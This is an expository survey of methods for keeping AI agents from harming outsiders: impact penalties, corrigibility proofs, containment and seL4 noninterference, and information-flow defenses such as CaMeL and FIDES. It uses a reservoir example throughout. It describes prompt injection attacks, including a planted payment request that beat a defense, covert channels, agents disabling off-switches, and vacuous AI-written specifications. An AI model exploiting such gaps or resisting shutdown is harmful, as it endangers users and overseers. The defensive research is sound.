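R is the reward for the task, G is the set of auxiliary goals, |G| is the number of those goals, and ∅ means doing nothing. Q_g(s, a) is the most reward for goal g that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only g, with later rewards counting for less. The weight λ plays the same role as β. The 2019 version divides the total change by a measure of the agent's current abilities instead of by the number of goals.

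The penalty applies to gains in the agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

Suppose the reservoir's engineers choose two auxiliary goals, storing water for irrigation and keeping room for floods. If the controller does nothing, these are worth 10 and 5. If it releases 7 units, they are worth 8 and 6. The mean change is

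(|8 − 10| + |6 − 5|)/2 = 1.5

Neither goal depends on the village, so the figure is the same whether or not the village exists. The engineers could add a third goal, letting people cross the ford, which is worth 9 if the controller does nothing and 1 if it releases 7. The mean change would then rise to (2 + 1 + 8)/3, or about 3.7.

That can change the controller's decision. Suppose λ is 1, each unit of water earns 0.5 in electricity, and a release of 6 leaves the three goals worth 8.3, 5.9 and 9.

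| | Release 7 | Release 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Revenue minus penalty, two goals | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Revenue minus penalty, three goals | −0.2 | 2.1 |

The controller floods the ford unless engineers add a third goal. But engineers who know enough to write that goal could simply have limited releases to 6.

### Whether arbitrary goals can protect outsiders

Proponents reply that the designers don't have to think of the right goal, because different goals often depend on the same things. Spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, and a broken machine makes it harder to produce anything it could have made. Turner and colleagues argue that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the correct one too, even if nobody can say what that is.

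The experiments used five gridworlds. In one, a person paced back and forth across the direct route to the agent's target, and contact removed the person from the world. Completing the task earned a reward of 1, and causing the side effect incurred a penalty of 2 that the agent never saw. The auxiliary goals were deliberately uninformative, with each assigning every state a random value between 0 and 1. An ordinary agent bumped into the person, while an agent with 30 random goals went around. A version that could plan ahead with a perfect model behaved as desired in all five worlds, including one where it had to leave its off-switch alone. In a world where the agent could wedge a crate into a corner, about five random goals were enough to prevent it from doing so.

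Random goals worked because the state included the person. Once the person is gone, the agent can no longer reach any state that includes them, and some of those states were among the best for many random goals. If the person had not been in the model, the states before and after the collision would have differed only in the agent's position.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove a theorem that covers all goals at once. Suppose the agent can reliably get from one state to another, and back again, in at most k steps each way. Take any goal that gives each state a reward between 0 and 1, and let γ < 1 be the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. The most that the agent can achieve from one state then differs from the most it can achieve from the other by at most

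(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

The highest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), so the difference is at most 1 − γᵏ times that total. The same bound holds for the correct goal if that goal depends only on the modeled state.

That proviso is decisive for the reservoir. Suppose the level is 60 and the inflow is a steady 3 units a day. If the controller releases 43 units, the level ends at 20 instead of 63. The streams can make up the difference in 15 days, and the controller could bring the level from 63 back down to 20 in one. With γ = 0.996, the default in the 2019 gridworlds, 1 − 0.996¹⁵ is about 0.06. The release can therefore change the value of any goal about the water level by at most about 6% of its maximum, even though it floods the ford.

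### Results in SafeLife

Gridworlds of this kind have only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain patterns, and is tested on whether it disturbs green patterns that don't affect its reward. The worlds have billions of states, and a small disturbance can spread.

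In 2020 Turner and colleagues trained agents in SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. To create it, they let an agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress its observations into one number, which they used as the reward. They compared the penalized agents with ordinary ones after five or six million training steps. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

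| Task | Side effects, compared with the ordinary agent | Reward for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These reductions are large for a goal that nobody designed to protect green cells, and they are the best evidence for the proponents' claim. But they fall far short of preventing damage, and the researchers evaluated the agents in the worlds used for training. In two of the four tasks, a crude penalty for any difference from the starting state protected the green cells better, though those agents earned less reward. Four or eight auxiliary goals gave disappointing results, which surprised the researchers because extra goals had helped in the gridworlds.

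Raising λ eventually made the agent stop moving, which left it harmless but useless. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff for other ways of constraining an agent, such as stopping its training early or keeping it close to an earlier version of itself. These methods reduce the risk from a badly chosen objective, but they also reduce what the system can achieve.

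The agent could observe the green cells on the grid while it explored. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent's auxiliary values may not reflect its more distant effects. Harm to the village is a good example, since the controller's gauges are at the dam.

SafeLife and the gridworlds predate today's AI agents, which use language models. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied side effects in these newer agents when evaluating them rather than when training them. One such evaluation, ToolEmu, replaces an agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so risky actions have no real consequences.

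### Putting other people into the reward

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent itself can still do. A dam controller never needs to cross the ford, so it could flood the ford without losing any ability of its own. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, argue that agents should consider the wellbeing and abilities of others, among whom they include natural systems such as waterways. When their agent finishes its task in state s′, it receives an additional reward of

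γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Each V is a value function, which gives the future reward that some other party can expect from a given state. P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much the agent cares about others, and α₁ multiplies its own reward. In one variant, min(V(s′), V(s₀)) replaces V(s′), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses reward if others end up worse off than they started, but earns nothing extra for making them better off.

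Giving even a small weight to another agent's reward can prevent a large loss to that agent. In one experiment, two agents shared a workshop with a single key, which each needed to build a box. When the first agent weighted its own reward at α₁ = 1 and the other's at α₂ close to zero, it left with the key, scoring −24 while the other scored −123. Returning the key would lower its own score by 1 point and raise the other's by 90, so it returned the key once α₂ exceeded 1/90. When α₂ exceeded 1, it let the other agent use the key first.

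If the sum included the villagers' value function, even a small α₂ might keep the ford dry. The designers wouldn't need to know exactly who lives downstream, because P can cover many possible parties. But every V assigns values to states of the model, so if the model omits the ford, no V can assign a higher value to keeping it dry. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't addressed how to obtain a realistic distribution of value functions, and that different parties' rewards may be on very different scales.

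*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) proposes a method meant to work without such a distribution. The agent estimates how another agent would fare by calculating the reward it would itself receive in the other's place. This requires the two agents to have similar goals and the first to know that the other exists. Bussmann and colleagues regard their method as a complement to impact measures.

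### From a penalty to a proved limit

A training penalty discourages harm but doesn't rule it out. With all three auxiliary goals, the reservoir controller keeps the ford dry when electricity earns 0.5 per unit of water. If the price rises to 3, releasing 7 units scores 21 − 3.7 = 17.3 and releasing 6 scores 18 − 0.9 = 17.1, so the controller releases 7 and floods the ford. The theorem in the 2019 paper by Turner and colleagues would not prevent this, because it proves only that the learning process converges.

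A verifier could instead reject any release with a mean change above, say, 2. With the third goal in place, that would block a release of 7 at any price. Without it, the same release has a mean change of 1.5 and passes, so the engineers could prove that the controller always respects the limit while the ford floods. (A limit on each release also doesn't limit what many releases add up to.)

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, study a variant of attainable utility preservation. They prove that its long-run average loss stays at or below a chosen target if the baseline action is harmless and every loss is observed. The second condition would fail if, for example, nobody reported a flood, because the flood would then count as no loss.

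Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves results about impact itself. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities, which reward it for deferring to a human, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease in that order. The utility for low impact is

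U₄ = −(1/k) Σ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Here u₁ to u_k are auxiliary goals that give each state a value between 0 and 1. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over states, written b before the agent acts and b′ afterwards. E is the expected value under that belief.

Theorem 1 concerns a single decision. It states that if the weights are far enough apart, every optimal policy has U₄ = 0. For impact, the condition is

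α₄ > (2B/|c_min|) · α₅

where B is the largest possible size of the task utility and |c_min| is the smallest penalty above zero. If B is 1 and |c_min| is 0.1, the weight on impact must be more than 20 times the weight on the task. No task reward can then buy even the smallest measurable impact, so the price of electricity would no longer matter.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can always send a truthful message without penalty, and that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged. But the reservoir's level changes overnight even with the gates shut. The proof works for any choice of auxiliary goals, so the only goal could be to keep the off-switch working. U₄ would then be 0 as long as the agent expected no change to the switch, whatever happened to the ford.

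Theorem 2 allows for imperfect learning. Let ε_model be the largest error in the agent's learned utility in any possible history, and let ε_ctrl be how far its policy falls short of the best one. The probability of any measurable impact is then at most

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)/Δ₃, where Δ₃ = |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅

If Δ₃ is 1 and both errors are 0.01, this is 5%. Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the worst-case error, which is much harder to establish. The error is also measured against the utility the designers intended to use, so leaving out the village doesn't count as an error.

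Theorem 3 extends the result to T rounds, for agents that discount later rewards by a factor γ per round. If the errors are exactly zero, the probability of failure is zero too. Otherwise the bound includes the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

The theorem also requires Δ₃ to exceed 2B_max · γ/(1 − γ), where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. Since Δ₃ is less than α₄ and B_max is more than 4α₄, this is possible only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. With γ = 0.1, the factor is 111 for three rounds and over a billion for ten, so even tiny errors make the bound vacuous. Nayebi gives a looser limit on γ, of at most one third, and proposes capping the rewards of more patient agents.

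Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate his conditions for corrigibility. He shows how a verifier can check an agent over a limited number of steps by repeated simulation, but the verifier needs an encoded description of the environment.

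## The case for proving the boundary instead of the world

World models and impact measures can protect only the external systems they represent. Containment instead restricts the routes by which an AI system can affect anything outside its environment. If no harmful effect can get out, engineers don't need to know what is outside. Computer scientists have worked on this idea since the 1970s, when they wanted to contain software written by other people.

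### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants it to do its job without leaking the data to the program's owner. One obvious leak would be to save the data in a file that the owner can read. Less obviously, the program can encode data in the bill, which the owner has to see. It can also alternate between heavy and light use of the computer, and a second program can read the pattern by measuring how fast the machine runs. Lampson pointed out that such a signal can carry data reliably however faint it is.

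He called the bill a legitimate channel and the computer's workload a covert channel, meaning one not intended for communication. He was concerned with secrecy, but harm can pass through the same channels. A message can crash a server, and a program that keeps a shared computer busy slows down everyone else's work.

The simplest remedy is total isolation, which forbids a confined program to call any other program. Lampson considered this quite impractical, since even reading a file involves the operating system. He proposed instead that the customer determine what goes into each channel, for example by calculating the bill from a published price list, and that the operating system enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. An easier option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably,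 according to lecture notes from Purdue University.

Designers also have to find the channels before they can close them. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Designers can therefore miss things inside the computer too, although it is far easier to survey than the world outside it.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference, a precise version of "nothing gets out". SRI, whose computer scientists developed the theory, explains that one part of a system doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first part does can affect what is later visible to the second.

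Take two users, Alice and Bob, who share a computer. Let w be any sequence of commands from the two of them, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without Alice's commands. Write out(w) for everything the computer shows Bob in response to his own commands. Alice doesn't interfere with Bob if, for every w,

out(w) = out(purge(w))

Say the computer has 100 units of storage. Alice saves a file of 30 units, and Bob asks how much space is free. The computer reports 70, but without Alice's command it would have reported 100, so Alice interferes with Bob. She could also harm him by filling the disk. The engineers can prevent both by reserving 50 units for each user. The number Bob sees then depends only on his own files, but he can never use more than 50 units, even when Alice's half is empty.

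Noninterference is much better suited to protecting outsiders than a definition of harm, because it doesn't require knowing what Bob values or is entitled to expect. Everything he sees is the same as if Alice weren't there. If an AI system took Alice's place and the rest of the world took Bob's, the proof would cover every outsider.

A noninterference proof would cover external systems only for effects included in the model. If the model leaves out timing, Alice can severely slow Bob's work without violating the noninterference equation. Interference is also hard to detect during operation. One trace is enough to show that a reservoir has passed its limit, but checking noninterference requires comparing two. An answer of 70 doesn't show whether Alice interfered unless we know what the answer would have been without her.

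### What the seL4 proofs establish

A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. The best-known verified example is seL4. According to the seL4 project, its proofs show that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification says and, for some processors, that the machine code matches the C code. Further security theorems show that a program cannot change data without authorization, stop other programs from using their resources, or obtain their confidential information. If an AI agent runs in one compartment, these theorems protect the software in the others.

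The seL4 kernel's original correctness proof took about 25 person-years. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues added a proof of a form of noninterference that applies to all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code. In their example, the first of two compartments can send notifications to the second, and the second can read one page of the first's memory, so information can flow from the first to the second but not back. The theorem assumes that the code in both compartments is malicious, and each may contain a complete copy of Linux.

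This guarantee requires a restrictive setup. The compartments must take turns on a fixed schedule, devices may not access memory directly, and every interrupt except the timer's must be disabled. One-way channels may not be removed while the system is running, because the removal would be detectable at both ends.

The kernel's developers also publish a list of their assumptions, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. They assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, that the hardware works as the model predicts, and that the kernel correctly manages the processor's caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data). They have since found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out.

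The developers admit that one assumption on the list is false. The confidentiality proof assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can travel, but the model leaves out timing. A program runs faster or slower depending on what the previous program left in the caches, much as in Lampson's example of the busy computer. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes continuing work on a proof that seL4 prevents such leaks. The proof depends on hardware that can clear all of this leftover state and then wait until a fixed time before the next program starts. Mainstream processors lack some of the necessary features, although an experimental RISC-V design now has them.

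The security theorems concern programs that share a computer, and they allow any effect that the configuration authorizes. An agent with permission to use the network card could overload a server on another continent without violating the theorems.

### A proof for every possible output

AI agents need such permissions to be useful, so containment has to deal with them. *Containment Verification*, by Royce Moon and Lav Varshney, concerns the software that turns an AI model's output into actions. In their scheme, the model can only choose from a fixed list of action types, such as reading a file or calling a tool, and fill in the details. The proof treats the model as a procedure that may return any action of those types. This applies nondeterminism to the AI model instead of the reservoir's inflow. The proof doesn't depend on the model's training or motives, and a more capable model is limited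 to the same list.

The proof compares two state machines. One is an abstract specification, and the other is a detailed model of the software. In each, a step starts in state s, receives an action a from the AI, produces an event e at the boundary and ends in state s′. The event might be a file being read, or nothing at all if the software rejects the action. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) determines whether the step is acceptable. Moon and Varshney require proofs that:

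- the abstract machine obeys its policy whatever actions the AI chooses;
- the two machines start in matching states;
- for every step of the detailed machine from a matching state, the abstract machine has a step with the same action and a corresponding event, and the two end in matching states again;
- if the abstract step obeys its policy, the detailed step obeys its own policy too.

The conclusion then follows step by step, as it did for the reservoir's invariant. Each step of the detailed machine matches an acceptable step of the abstract one and leaves the two machines in matching states for the next step. This kind of argument, called refinement, lets engineers prove safety for a simple machine and carry the result over to a complicated one.

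Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. They proved that an agent can read files only inside its workspace folder, can call only approved tools and must stop after a set number of steps. Claude models wrote most of the formal material in a seven-stage process that produced the specification, the detailed model and the refinement proof in Dafny. Dafny checked the proof and then compiled the verified program to Python. In four runs on two example agents, Dafny accepted every final proof, taking at most 2.5 seconds for each path through the program.

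An AI system that writes a specification may just describe what the code already does. Moon and Varshney therefore had the AI write the safety property without seeing the code. They also deliberately damaged each proof to check that Dafny would reject it. These precautions did not prevent every empty specification. One example agent was meant to read only approved documents, but the specification template had a field for tool calls and none for documents. In a comparison run where the AI could see the code, it recorded nothing in the tool-call field. "Every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no recorded calls, and the specification passed all the checks without limiting which documents the agent could read. The version written without access to the code avoided the problem by recording documents in the tool-call field.

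For the guarantee to apply to the running system, every external effect must also pass through the verified software. The guarantee doesn't cover bugs in Python, the operating system or the hardware, so Moon and Varshney recommend using a sandbox as well. The sandbox has weaknesses too, such as a Linux flaw disclosed in April 2026 after going unnoticed for nearly a decade.

### Can a boundary policy prevent harm to a recipient?

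Moon and Varshney call a property boundary-enforceable if engineers can state it in terms of the AI's action, the action's details, the resulting event and the system's own state. One example is "The agent never sends data to an unapproved address." They argue that many of the most serious dangers have this form, including theft of a model's weights, destruction of files and irreversible payments. Truthfulness does not have this form because it depends on what the AI's words mean.

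The property "this permitted request damages its recipient" is not boundary-enforceable either. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 requests to an approved server, which a large server can handle but a small one can't without crashing. The two cases may have the same values of s, a, e and s′ inside the boundary. If they do, Π must return the same result for both, so no boundary policy can allow the harmless requests and block the harmful ones.

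Engineers can add the server's capacity to the system's state, but then they have to find out the capacity of an external system and keep that information up to date, which is world modeling on a small scale. Or they can set one limit for all recipients that even the weakest could handle, which may mean sending no requests at all. In practice they would probably compromise on something like ten requests a minute. They could easily prove that the system stays within that limit, but the limit might still be too high for some servers.

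### Tracking information in AI agents

Other designs restrict an agent's actions according to where its information comes from. They mainly defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in an email or web page and the agent mistakes it for instructions.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL divides the agent between two language models. One sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted material, such as emails, but cannot use tools. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, the system also attaches a record to each piece of data of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or denies the call. The guarantee is that untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs but cannot add steps that the program didn't contain. (This guarantee does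 not automatically extend to a team of such agents.)

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The agent can pass untrusted text along without reading it. When it needs to know something about the text, a separate model can give it a yes-or-no answer, which carries only one bit and leaves little room for an attack. This follows Lampson's suggestion to limit how much a channel can carry.

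FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Its policies stop secret data from flowing directly to people who shouldn't see it, but someone who observes which tools the agent calls may still infer part of a secret. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because noninterference would essentially prevent an agent from writing anything public after using a tool that might read a secret.

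FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with planted attacks, using the language model GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. With the policy checks on, no attack made either the ordinary agent or FIDES break the policies. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed without attacks.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
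|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The average over the four settings fell from 84% without checks to 42% with them, and FIDES raised it to 50%. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

CaMeL has a similar drawback. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested it with five language models in teams of agents. Even without any data policies, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because CaMeL must write its program before it sees any data, so it cannot add a step when it finds something unexpected. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports another rerun, in which CaMeL blocked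 all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policies roughly halved its success on banking tasks, to 37.5%. They also found gaps in how it tracks information, so they built an agent framework and proved a noninterference theorem for it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The theorem covers every program written in the framework, including those an AI writes while the agent is running. To keep the agent useful, they let it mark chosen pieces of untrusted data as trusted. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

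Those two attacks succeeded on a task in which the user told the agent to make the payment described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The user had authorized a payment based on the file, and the data's origin could not show that the request was fraudulent. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as the limit of information-flow defenses in general, because three other systems had trouble with similar ones.

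These designs were also built to protect the agent's user rather than bystanders. FIDES assumes that the user's own messages are trustworthy. If the user asks for something that would crash another firm's server, or the model misjudges what the server can handle, the call may still pass every label check and go through.

### Isolation and usefulness

The reservoir's operators can use containment too. Their AI system still picks a release r each day, but the water now has to pass through a gate that lets out at most c units. The actual release is min(r, c), which is never more than c. This proof needs no model of the streams or the valley, and it holds even if the AI system is trying to flood the village.

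The operators still have to choose c. If c = 0, no water gets out and the ford stays dry at first. But at least 3 units flow in each day, so a reservoir that starts at 50 passes 80 within 11 days and may eventually spill over the dam. The riverbed below also has no water for the fish or the villagers. As with the fixed rule, the limit has to be 6 to keep the ford dry and still control the level through a long wet spell. To find that limit, the operators need to know the largest inflow and how much water the ford can take, although the proof about the gate uses neither fact.

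Even with c = 6, the proof covers only the amount of water, not its temperature. If the villagers later built a footbridge that floods at 4 units, the theorem would still hold when the footbridge flooded.

AI agents face the same tradeoff. An agent with no network, tools or readers cannot harm outsiders, but it is also useless. Even a system that only answers questions affects the world, because people act on its answers. Each additional channel makes the agent more useful but leaves open what happens to the people or systems it reaches. If the agent has a tool that can run any command, the proof would show only that the agent runs commands. Moon and Varshney note that such a tool makes the guarantee nearly worthless, whereas a short list of specific actions gives a strong one.

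Defenders of containment can accept all this and still argue that their job is easier. The dam's operators needed only two facts about the valley to choose c, rather than a model of everything water can do there. The seL4 developers similarly argue that a complete list of assumptions lets people who want to trust the system examine a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. Murray and colleagues add that security evaluators can concentrate on checking those assumptions. Moon and Varshney argue that matching a specification to the running software depends on engineering effort and doesn't get harder as AI becomes more capable. Outsiders can also read and dispute a list of permitted actions, as they can with a world model.

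This reply is convincing when each channel leads to a few known recipients. If an agent can write to three databases, its developers can ask the three owners what their systems can handle and set limits accordingly. Permission to contact any website is also a single line in the list, but it covers millions of servers whose owners the developers can't all consult. They would have to rely on a general assumption about what servers can handle or give up much of the agent's usefulness.

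## The case that a proof cannot bound what its model omits

Every method described so far eventually needs some fact about outsiders, such as how much water the ford can take or how much traffic a server can handle. Sceptics argue that these facts provide most of the protection and that no proof can supply them. Andrew Dickson's long essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* have shaped the debate. Nora Ammann has published a reply to both, and Steve Omohundro has answered the critics at length. The two sides are closer than the talk's title suggests, because Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a program-testing tool with about a million users, likes formal verification and mainly objects to exaggerated claims for it.

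One of his objections does not apply to the designs Ammann defends, because their verifier checks proposed actions rather than the network. He points out that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for today's verification tools, and Ammann largely agrees.

### Proofs about symbols, harm in the world

Like Smith in 1985, Dickson starts from the point that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail. Their proof did not cover the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the rover's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut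 the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that instead of solving the safety problem, world models have "just moved it around a bit", because somebody must now show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on threat modeling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

Ammann replies that a model must be accurate but need not be exact. If a machine is safe at any temperature below 50, a model that specifies only that limit is good enough, provided the temperature does stay below 50. The reservoir model's limits on inflow work the same way. Ammann also cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was hard to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to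 beat most human players.

The robot is evidence that a rough model can be useful, although, as Ammann notes, the springs have no certified error bound. But when the robot misses a ball, its engineers can see that something is wrong, whereas the controller could flood the ford for years before anybody at the dam heard about it. Ammann's reply answers the complaint that models are imprecise well, but it doesn't help when they are incomplete. The dam's engineers could write "between 3 and 6" only because they knew that streams fed the reservoir.

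Dickson also argues that a model needs detailed data about the present state of the world, which can be extremely hard to get. Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Omohundro answers that a proof can often do without such data. Take a weight on a frictionless spring. If m is its mass, v its speed, x its distance from the resting point and k the stiffness of the spring, then the total energy

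E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. Since ½mv² can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). With an energy of 8 joules and a stiffness of 4 newtons per meter, the weight stays within 2 meters forever, and we don't need to know where it started. This is a strong reply to the demand for complete data. But the bound doesn't tell us whether somebody is standing within those 2 meters, and it fails if somebody gives the weight a push.

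### Resisting attack and doing no damage

A participant in the same debate, who favors proof-carrying code, pointed out that proving a program resists attack requires only the program's own code, even though the proof must cover every input anybody could send it. Proving that the program does no damage also depends on the code of every external system it might reach. The participant's example was an old version of the MySQL database server with an undiscovered bug that a series of ordinary requests happens to trigger. The program's developers can't write a rule against triggering the bug because they don't know what it is.

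Omohundro mostly works on the easier side of this asymmetry. He says he focuses on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, which means proving things about the potential victims. If the other firm verified its own server, it would depend much less on the good behavior of everyone else's agents. This is probably the best protection that proofs can offer an outsider, but the outsider has to do the work, or at least install the result. It also works only for things that people can engineer to a specification, which excludes rivers and people.

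### Every strategy rests on assumptions

The defenders also reply that any plan for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can build a model good enough to ensure some property, then presumably nobody can ensure that property by any method.

The advocates are right that proofs are not alone in relying on assumptions. Suppose one team proves that the controller is safe and another runs it for a year and sees no problems. The second team assumes that next year will resemble this one. That assumption is no more certain than the proof's assumed limit on the inflow, and the team may never have written it down.

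But the reply doesn't show that the assumptions hold. If a storm brings 9 units of water, the village is no safer just because the testers would have missed it too. The reply also leaves out a difference between the two methods. The trial is run in the real valley, which contains the ford, so an angry villager may complain in the first month. The engineers could check their proof a thousand times without discovering the problem, because their model has no ford. This is a good reason to do both, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend.

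They also argue, more ambitiously, that the most worrying AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, which no system can do in a world too chaotic to predict. So if AI becomes that dangerous, good enough world models must be possible. This may be true of deliberate harm, but a planner only has to predict what affects its plan. A burglar needs to understand the lock and the alarm, not how the owner will get by without the money. Similarly, the controller that floods the ford makes no predictions about the village.

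Omohundro's favorite evidence is bridges, of which there are about 5 million. Engineers have precise rules for building them, and the bridges rarely fail. He suggests encoding the rules in a proof language, so that anybody could check that a design follows them without trusting the designer. A critic replied that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand, and that somebody who wanted it to collapse could find a design that obeyed every rule and still fell. Omohundro agreed that current practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, but he sees that as a reason to prove more.

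The bridge they discussed most was the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and drifted into one of its piers. Six people died. Omohundro used the collapse to argue for better safety engineering, but another participant asked how anybody could have proved that the ship would keep its power. The proof would be hopeless in a model based on fundamental physics but trivial in a circuit diagram, where power sources don't fail. Omohundro answered that engineers can't rule out physical failures but can limit their probability and the damage they do.

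That is a sensible aim, but it falls some way short of what most people mean by a guarantee. In a later exchange, Hatfield-Dodds remarked that runtime monitors would be pointless if their designers really had a guarantee. Advocates can reply that the guarantee holds only under certain conditions, which the monitor checks. He also complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed settings when they argue that the method is feasible, and powerful general-purpose AI when they argue that it is needed, though he allowed that different people often make the two arguments. Ammann is fairly careful about this, and considers the method unsuitable for chatbots and best for fields with solid science, such as power grid management.

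Even before AI reaches superhuman levels, it seems able to help with one important modeling task, noticing what a model leaves out. Dickson expected AI to be of little help with models before that point, because human experts had already spent millions of hours on the problem. Ammann proposes AI assistants that search a specification for gaps and surprising consequences. A system that has read a lot about dams would surely flag that people might live downstream, but it could not work out the height of an unmapped ford or the capacity of a server whose owner keeps it secret.

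### The dispute over DNA synthesis

The two sides argued most concretely about machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro would require a safety proof before such a machine runs. They also wanted AI to produce only biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans".

Hatfield-Dodds said that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Dickson argued that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life.

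Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark meant for a biosafety board to list approved DNA sequences and sign them cryptographically, and for the machine to refuse to make anything else. They had never meant a machine to work out which DNA is harmless. Secure hardware would delete its keys if anybody tampered with it. This design is far more feasible than the one the critics attacked, and it would be a real improvement, because at the time anybody could buy a machine with no such controls for a few thousand dollars.

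It also changes what the proof is about. On the critics' reading, the proof has to show that

if the machine makes sequence s, then s is harmless.

On Omohundro's version, it shows that

if the machine makes sequence s, then s is on the list.

The first statement follows from the second only if we assume that everything on the list is harmless, and that assumption comes from the board. If the board approves a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it, and the theorem will still be true. The experts on the board now judge what is harmful, instead of the prover. They may well be the right people to do so, but they must rely on laboratory evidence and experience.

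Ammann takes a middle position, arguing that we can guarantee a virus can't infect people without simulating a body. It would be enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and to reject the sequence if so. Because this check overapproximates the danger, it would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says her wider plan is beyond current capabilities. Still, her proposal counters Dickson's claim that only a full simulation would do. But the check covers only one kind of harm to one species. A virus that attacks only wheat would pass, and so might a sequence that harms people without infecting them.

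### Unsound or vacuous

The first reservoir model leaves out the ford. If the omission means that nothing happens there, the model is false, and we can't apply a proof that relies on it to the real valley. If it means that anything might happen there, the model is a sound overapproximation, but nobody can use it to prove that the ford stays dry.

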